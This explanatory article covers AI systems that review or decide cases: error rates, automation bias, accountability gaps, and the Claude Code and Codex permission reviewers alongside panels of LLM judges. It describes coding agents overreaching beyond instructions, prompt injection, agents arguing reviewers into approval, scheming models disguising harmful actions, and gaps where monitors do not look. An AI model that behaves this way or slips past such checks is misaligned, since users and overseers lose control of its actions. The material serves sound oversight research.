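# AI systems as reviewers and judges: delegating oversight, appeals and legal decisions to AI

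## What it means to let an AI system review or decide

An AI reviewer is an AI system that judges an output, an action or a dispute, either in place of a person or before a person does. Many are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read a document and write a verdict on it. Software companies use AI reviewers to approve the actions of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs for a user. The American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private dispute resolution, uses one to draft awards, the binding decisions that end an arbitration.

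Reviewing differs from most other tasks people give AI systems because a verdict changes someone's situation. A user can ignore a poor answer from a chatbot, but a trader whose account stays closed after an automated appeal has lost a source of income, perhaps because of a mistake that nobody examined.

### Three roles and two kinds of case

An AI reviewer can advise a person who decides, as when a bank's system recommends refusing a loan and an employee makes the decision. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect. An AI reviewer can also decide subject to a human appeal, so that the refusal takes effect at once and the applicant may ask an employee to look again. Or it can be the final reviewer, whose verdict takes effect with no further check that the affected person can obtain. A bank may still improve such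 a system by auditing a sample of its refusals, but the audit doesn't give a rejected applicant a way to have the decision reconsidered.

These roles are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes which accounts to restructure, freeze or pass to debt collectors. A human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each over eight hours without a break. If the reviewer works at that pace and agrees with nearly everything, the AI system is effectively making the decisions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends.

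What the AI reviews matters as much as its role. It may judge the work of another AI system, such as a piece of code, which someone can often run to check the verdict. It may instead judge a dispute between people or organisations, where at least one side stands to lose something and will want reasons, and there may be no test that settles who was right. An appeal against an automatic account ban belongs to both kinds, since the reviewer judges both a machine's earlier decision and a dispute between a customer and a company.

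### Why institutions delegate, and who checks the checker

The plainest reason to let an AI system review work is volume. An AI system can write a twenty-page report in seconds, but a person needs hours to check it, as Bara (2026) points out in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI. Once machines produce the work, human checking becomes the bottleneck. Bara adds that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet checking the output requires those same people's skills.

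Cost and speed also make it hard to have a person check each decision, and this argument predates language models. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, discussed a program that diagnosed lung cancer from microscope images in places without a senior pathologist. Requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. He also described software that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building and handles too many variables too quickly for anyone to supervise it as it runs. AI agents that carry out long tasks raise the same difficulty. Darapaneni and her co-authors conclude that a person cannot approve each of an agent's actions individually.

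Human reviewers get tired. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make the problem worse. An AI reviewer does not tire by the three-hundredth item, which is a real advantage. A fair comparison is with the tired employee who would otherwise do the job, not with an ideal judge.

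When an organisation delegates review to an AI system, someone still has to check the reviewer. Delegation saves no work if a person must repeat every review, but unless someone repeats some of them, the organisation cannot tell how often the reviewer errs. A second AI reviewer helps only with the mistakes it does not share with the first. Bara warns that as AI becomes more capable, the effort of checking it becomes harder to justify, even as the consequences of not checking grow. The practical solution is to test the reviewer on a limited number of items whose correct answers somebody already knows.

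### How to count a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose an AI reviewer examines 100 items, of which 10 are bad and 90 are acceptable. The numbers here are invented.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Acceptable items | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad items the reviewer lets through, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable items it blocks, here 9 out of 90, or 10%.

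A single accuracy figure would hide both. This reviewer judges 88 of 100 items correctly. One that approved everything unread would judge 90 correctly but miss every bad item. The table also shows why appeals matter. Although the false-alarm rate is only 10%, more than half of the blocked items (9 of 16) were acceptable. This happens whenever bad items are rare, so a low false-alarm rate alone is no reason to deny people an appeal.

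Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of another, and whoever sets the balance decides who will bear the errors. The makers of the lung-cancer program in Matthias's example made it very unlikely that the program would call a sick patient healthy, but took much less care to keep it from calling a healthy patient sick. That is a sensible choice for cancer, but it causes healthy patients fear and expense.

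Every figure in the table depends on ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the reviewer under test. For software, testers can create ground truth by planting flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that automated systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers could calculate the 14% miss rate because they knew where the flaws were. Researchers can't create a known correct answer for a contract dispute in this way. They can compare an AI verdict with what human judges decided, but that measures agreement, and the judges may have been wrong. An error rate for disputes is therefore less informative than one for code.

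### What happens to the person who checks

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads them to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag, two kinds of error that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from earlier research on people and automation. The paper extends the concern to AI by testing whether a language model that audits code relies too heavily on a scanning tool's assurances.

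Missing a problem is the harder error to guard against. In the table above, nothing distinguishes the 3 bad items the reviewer let through from the 81 good ones. A person who looks only at what the AI reviewer blocked will never see the 3 bad items.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue. In 560 assessments, AI advice moved their estimates across a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an initial mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgment (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not change how often AI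 advice overturned correct judgments, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

Other evidence suggests that people do not simply accept whatever an AI recommends. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These low figures, however, count only cases in which someone followed wrong advice, not problems that the AI failed to flag. A human check is worth something, but how much depends on the time, effort and information that the job allows, and an institution that relies on one ought to measure its value.

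### Oversight is not accountability

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when needed, to reduce the risk of harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an overseer needs for this to work: causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (knowing the relevant facts), self-control (staying in command of their own conduct) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly).

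Accountability is a person's or organisation's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. In the standard account, set out by the political scientist Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, breaks this relationship into five elements and holds that accountability exists only when all five are present. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, the lender is the actor, a court or ombudsman is the forum, lending law is the standard, the hearing is the process, and an order to pay compensation is the consequence. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), suffering harm from a blameworthy action is almost always enough to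 entitle someone, such as the loan applicant, to demand an explanation.

An AI reviewer can take over much of the monitoring and even the intervening, but it cannot be the actor in Bovens's accountability relationship. It can generate an explanation, but it has no money, licence or reputation of its own to lose, so Bara writes that nobody can hold an AI system accountable in any meaningful organisational or legal sense. Delegating a review to AI therefore leaves the duty with whoever held it before.

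In the imagined case of the lender, Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the lender is still responsible for every account freeze, even though the employee approved them all. They treat the approvals as evidence that the lender designed its oversight badly. They offer this as a proposition, because no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

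### Where responsibility goes missing

An accountability gap exists when a decision harms someone and nobody has to answer for it. Writers have described several ways in which nobody, or the wrong person, can be held responsible.

Matthias bases his responsibility gap on the idea that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. If a machine works as its maker specified, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the maker is. This division fails for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the operator nor the maker can predict what it will do. His example is a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the company misses an important meeting.

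The argument is stronger on blame than on compensation. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, yet a law can make a company pay for harm it did not foresee. Some AI reviewers also do not keep learning while in use. If a reviewer's parameters stay fixed, an organisation can measure its error rate before relying on it. Matthias anticipated this reply and rejected it because a known error rate does not guarantee that the next decision will be correct. That is true, but such a guarantee seems too much to require. A company that knows its reviewer wrongly blocks one in ten acceptable items, and uses it anyway, can be asked to defend that choice.

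Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), described the problem of many hands, which is that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, retells a well-known example from computing, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses. So many programmers and executives were behind the machine that the responsibility of key individuals became obscure. AI review adds contributors, such as the company that develops the model, another company that writes its instructions, and the employee who sets the threshold for blocking. Thompson did not accept that responsibility disappears when many people contribute, and he wanted to assess each person by what they caused and what they intended.

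Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had no power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but here the person takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief spoke of possible charges against the safety driver, although Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's built-in safety features were off. In the Therac-25 case, by contrast, investigators had spent months on the causes before the story reached the public, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. An employee who has 96 seconds for each approval could easily become a moral crumple zone.

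### Four questions for every case

An AI reviewer that reads only one party's account, or only an agent's description of its own work, has to infer what happened from indirect evidence. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were in a similar position in 1979. As Elish recounts, they had no direct reading of a critical water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor overheated.

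Describing how often an AI system is wrong requires both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and an explanation of where the ground truth came from.

A right of appeal gives little protection if the affected person never learns that an AI system made the decision, or if the same system decides the appeal.

When an AI system reviews or decides a case, a named person or organisation should have to explain the verdict, be able to reverse it and bear the consequences if it was wrong.

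## Coding agents whose actions are approved by a second model

A coding agent issues commands that read or change files, run programs or send data over a network. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore have a setting in which they ask the user for approval before running a command that might do harm. In 2026 both companies added a setting in which a second AI model approves or refuses these commands instead of the user.

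Anthropic released its version, auto mode, on 24 March 2026, as Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and at first users had to turn it on. On 14 August it became the default for most individual and team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). By late November Anthropic listed it as the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. It had also announced that most of its other Claude apps would switch to this default at the end of October. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026, and a user or an administrator has to turn it on.

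### Why the companies replaced the user's click

In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual commands. This comparison is also imperfect, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy but rarely reject a single command for that reason.

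Many users had stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff had told Codex to run any command that begins with "python", which covers any program written in that language, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026).

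Research from outside the two companies supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The code had not become shorter, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the command.

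Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they seldom watch an agent while it works. They put their effort into writing instructions beforehand and checking the result afterwards. Checking afterwards is a sensible way to catch bad code, but it is too late to stop a command that deletes something.

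### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, and copies of it may exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted this example from its internal log of incidents. In auto mode the command goes through these steps:

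1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or an administrator has written. A rule can forbid a command, force a prompt to the user or put the command on an allowlist, so that it runs at once. Auto mode suspends allowlist rules that would let almost any program run, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, with a few exceptions. Users can normally undo such edits.
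3. Everything else goes to the AI reviewer, which first acts as a fast filter. It gives a bare yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. An action that passes the filter runs.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the reviewer goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. If the second verdict is also to block, the command does not run. The agent receives the refusal with a reason, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
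6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

The deletion in the example would fail at the fourth step because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The sixth step works only when there is a user to ask. Some runs are fully automatic, for example when another program starts Claude Code overnight. In March, Anthropic ended such a run after repeated refusals. Now Claude Code refuses the action and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

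Much of the reviewer's job is to decide what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's defaults include a few prohibitions that no request can lift while auto mode is on, such as the one on sending private data to an outside address. The user can lift most others by naming the exact action. For example, Anthropic says that "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything yet, and the reviewer will then block actions it would otherwise allow. But these limits exist only in the text of the conversation and may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule instead.

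### Why the reviewer does not read the agent's explanations

Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the results of earlier commands and the agent's own prose, including any explanation of why a command is safe.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations because the agent might argue it into a bad decision. An agent that is close to finishing a task can make a plausible case for one more step, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. A reviewer that read this would be judging the argument as well as the action. Leaving out the results of the agent's actions protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page to take control of an agent. A separate filter scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they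 look suspicious.

This protection also deprives the reviewer of some relevant information. If the agent cancels a computing job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by having Claude Code supply facts that do not depend on the agent's account. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the reviewer the result.

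Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the command results to what the reviewer saw, and the reviewer did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. When it saw only the commands, without the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Without those messages, a reviewer can still recognise a destructive command but cannot tell whether the user wanted it.

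### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can write only to certain folders and, by default, cannot reach the network. Commands that stay inside the sandbox need no approval. To act outside it, the agent must request approval, and under Auto-review a second Codex agent decides whether to grant it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the roles are separate because the first agent has a task to complete, which creates pressure to treat the boundary as an obstacle, while the second only has to decide whether the action should run. However, both companies use reviewers from the same family of models as the agents they check, and a model may be too lenient towards the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

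According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer reads the agent's visible updates to the user and the relevant command results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. The reviewer can therefore find out whose computing job the agent is about to cancel, but it also reads text written by the agent or an outsider, which Anthropic's reviewer never receives. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which tested the reviewers in three coding agents on 372 cases, describes this difference in evidence between Codex and Claude Code.

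A refusal has much the same effect in both products. Codex gives its agent the reason and tells it to either find a materially safer approach or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The snapshot measures how much interruption the reviewer saves, but it does not establish whether the 713 approvals were safe or the 7 refusals correct, which would require ground truth for each action.

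### The first error rates

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on actions for which the correct decision was already known. To measure false alarms, it used 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions. To measure misses, it used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | False-alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
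|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second row describes the product people use. The reasoning check can only release actions that the filter has held, so it lowers the false-alarm rate but can never lower the miss rate. For every 10,000 acceptable commands, it cuts the number wrongly blocked from about 850 to about 40, but the share of overreaching actions that get through more than doubles. With 850 interruptions, users might well have gone back to turning off every check, so the tradeoff is easy to defend, but Anthropic made it on their behalf.

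The 17% comes from only 52 cases, which is too few for a precise rate, but the cases are valuable because real agents attempted these actions while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. The title *Explicit authorization scope* suggests another remedy, which is to state clearly what the user has authorised.

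OpenAI tested its reviewer on artificial cases because dangerous actions were too rare in its own traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overreached. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases from three serious categories of attack, and 90.2% of those from all categories, including data deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the remaining cases too minor to matter. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it refused is an upper limit on its false-alarm rate, because users may have been wrong to approve some of those requests.

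None of these tests had a person review the same cases, so it is unclear whether a miss rate of 17% is better or worse than the user's would be.

### People and the model on the same commands

Anthropic published such a comparison in August. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

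The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed.

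| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the person and the model both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, together they would catch 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. The model alone catches 89.0%. Adding the person would raise the catch rate by about half a percentage point but would bring back every prompt that auto mode was meant to remove.

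People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed. If they had caught these at the same 13.6% rate, they would have stopped about 16. People and the model therefore failed on the same items more often than chance would produce, which is called making correlated errors. Presumably some commands looked less dangerous to both.

The calculation is based on testers who were tired and approved nearly everything. A person who saw only a few difficult cases, selected by some other method, might do much better. But they might do worse if they knew a model had already approved each command and they trusted the model.

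### Twenty dangerous actions in ten thousand

Catch rates from a study in which every session contains a dangerous command are a poor guide to an ordinary working week. For example, agents might propose 10,000 actions that need approval, of which only 20 are dangerous. The figure of 20 is invented, but the error rates are the published ones.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
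|---|---|---|---|
| Person answering every prompt | 2.7 | 17.3 | up to 299 |
| Auto mode, March miss rate | 16.6 | 3.4 | 40 |
| Auto mode, August catch rate | 17.8 | 2.2 | 40 |
| Auto-review | 18.1 | 1.9 | up to 90 |

The person's catch rate comes from the 1,053 testers. The person's false alarms come from the 3% of prompts that users reject in real use, assuming that each rejected command was acceptable. The false alarms in both auto mode rows come from the March test. Auto-review's catch rate comes from the artificial overreach cases, and its false alarms assume that users were right to approve every request the reviewer refused.

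The rates come from tests that used different actions and definitions of danger, so they can't be used to rank Auto-review against auto mode. A difference of one or two actions between them is not meaningful. But the gap between 2.7 and 16.6 is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error in the inputs.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 70% of the actions auto mode blocks in this example are acceptable (40 of roughly 57). That share of mistakes would be intolerable if the system were closing bank accounts, but here the agent usually just reads the refusal and tries something else. The two or three dangerous actions that get through are a bigger concern, and nobody is notified about them.

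### Is the model really safer?

Anthropic concluded in August that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. The strongest support for this is a study of 1,053 testers, but several of its limits favour the model. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they did not know the code as its owner would. They also could not lose customers or have to explain a mistake to colleagues, which gave them less reason than a developer would have to stop a command that would delete their own production database. Anthropic also reported no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the human reviewers, so the study does not show how many harmless commands each would have refused.

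The planted command may also have been easier for the reviewer to catch. The vendor inserted a clearly dangerous command into unrelated work, and the reviewer works by comparing commands with the user's request. Overreach by a real agent is harder to spot because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. This may partly explain why auto mode caught 89% of the planted commands in August and 83% of the real cases in March, although Anthropic also changed the reviewer in between.

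On the other hand, real users may be even less watchful than the testers, because people are poor at spotting rare events and most developers encounter dangerous commands far less often than once per session. *Habituation at the Gate* supports this suspicion with data from real projects showing that human review weakens with practice, but the data cannot show that a model's review is good.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

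This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users in May and June had chosen auto mode, and they may have chosen it for safer work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often in one group than in the other. The grader was also a model, and if it has the same blind spots as the reviewer, it will miss harms that the reviewer let through, making auto mode look better than it is.

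Two outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer in response to a first batch, the miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement extended beyond the first batch. Apollo designed the attacks to be hard, so the 7% does not directly measure how often the reviewer misses problems in ordinary work.

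Anthropic commissioned the second firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. With all checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, and Auto-review cut that rate by more than two thirds. Anthropic presented the results as favouring auto mode, but in this test the Claude models' own resistance stopped most of the attacks, and Auto-review lowered the success rate more than auto mode did. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the result.

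Both companies sell the agents whose reviewers they measured, and both gain if the agents can run for hours without stopping. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment still deserves weight, because the gap it found is too large for the flaws above to explain easily, but it shows only that the model is safer than a user who approves commands out of habit. The model may not be safer than a developer who reads each command carefully. Anthropic wrote in its March post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a developer.

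### What the companies tell users not to rely on

Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Auto-review. Its testers found cases where the reviewer approved commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees.

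They add that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. Auto mode has a similar gap, since edits inside the project folder and commands on the user's allowlist mostly skip the reviewer. A check at the boundary will also miss a milder problem. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than asked while staying within the folders the developers had opened to them.

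When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI combines the reviewer with fixed restrictions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limits on where Codex may write and which websites it may reach, and rules that block certain commands outright. These restrictions do not depend on a model's judgment, so they hold even when the reviewer is wrong.

### Who can contest a verdict

A user who disagrees with a refusal in Claude Code can pick the action from a list of recently blocked ones and mark it for another attempt, state the request more precisely, or leave auto mode and approve the command by hand. In Codex, the user can approve a refused action for one retry. The same reviewer then checks the action again and takes the user's approval into account, but it can still refuse if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal.

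Users can overrule most of the reviewing model's refusals, but its approvals are final because the command runs at once. The person harmed may not be the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague. If the reviewer approved that command, the colleague would find out only after the work was gone.

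When a person approves a command manually, that person can be held responsible for it, though this is often unfair if they have already answered fifty prompts that afternoon. With automatic review, no person approves the command, so responsibility falls on the organisation that runs the agent, which can switch auto mode off for its staff or write rules that no model may override. Because auto mode is now the default, an organisation can delegate approval to a model without anyone there having chosen to do so.

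A company can only explain what a coding agent did if it has kept a record. OpenAI logs its employees' requests to Codex, each approval decision and the results of the commands. When a security alert points to Codex, another AI system reads the logs first and passes its analysis to the company's security staff, who decide whether the agent did something wrong.

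## Panels of AI judges that make the same mistakes

Auto mode and Auto-review both let a single model decide whether a command runs. Asking several models and following the majority could make such decisions safer. Researchers who test AI systems already use panels of LLM judges, language models that grade other models' output. A panel helps only if its members err on different items, and current models often err on the same ones.

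### What independence is worth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set out the argument for panels in 1785. His jury theorem applies when voters choose between two answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the panel grows.

If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least five of them err on the same item. If the nine always give the same verdict, the majority is right 80% of the time, and eight of the judges add cost without improving accuracy.

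Real panels fall somewhere in between. To find out where, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges, n_eff is the effective number of votes, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same items. To derive the formula, suppose each judge's error has variance v. The average of n independent judges then has variance v/n, while the average of n correlated judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the second expression equal to v/n_eff gives the formula.

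If nine judges are worth two independent votes, then 1 + 8r = 9/2 = 4.5, so the correlation r between their errors is about 0.44. Adding more judges at that correlation helps very little. A hundred would be worth 2.26 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1/r, or about 2.3.

### How often models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce 33% agreement. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which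 have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes are the same. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13 points more often than two average ones.

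Kim and colleagues also simulated how this affects people who seek a second opinion. Twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas choosing interviewees independently at random would have left out 0.3%. Some applicants may have suited none of the firms, which all used the same job description, so the 20% is not an error rate. Still, applying to another firm gave applicants much less of a fresh chance than it would have if the firms' decisions had been independent.

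Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they do so on 91%, their similarity score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though the researchers compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers.

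Nine AI judges also graded other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. After allowing for accuracy, all nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A judge that shares a mistake with the model it is grading will mark that mistake as correct. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Qwen model scored 41%.

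### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli gave four tests of 1,000 items each to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations for an event. The correct answer in these three tests was the one most of 100 people had chosen. In RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two chatbot replies, and the benchmark supplied the correct answers.

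| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tests and roughly tied with it on the fourth. In a majority vote, several weaker judges with the same misconception can outvote a better one. On MNLI, removing any one of six particular judges would have made the panel more accurate. However, an organisation cannot simply use the best judge, because it needs correct answers to identify it. The best judge was a Qwen model on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench.

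All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items, but they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A company that has a person review only the cases where its AI reviewers disagree would miss all 29 errors.

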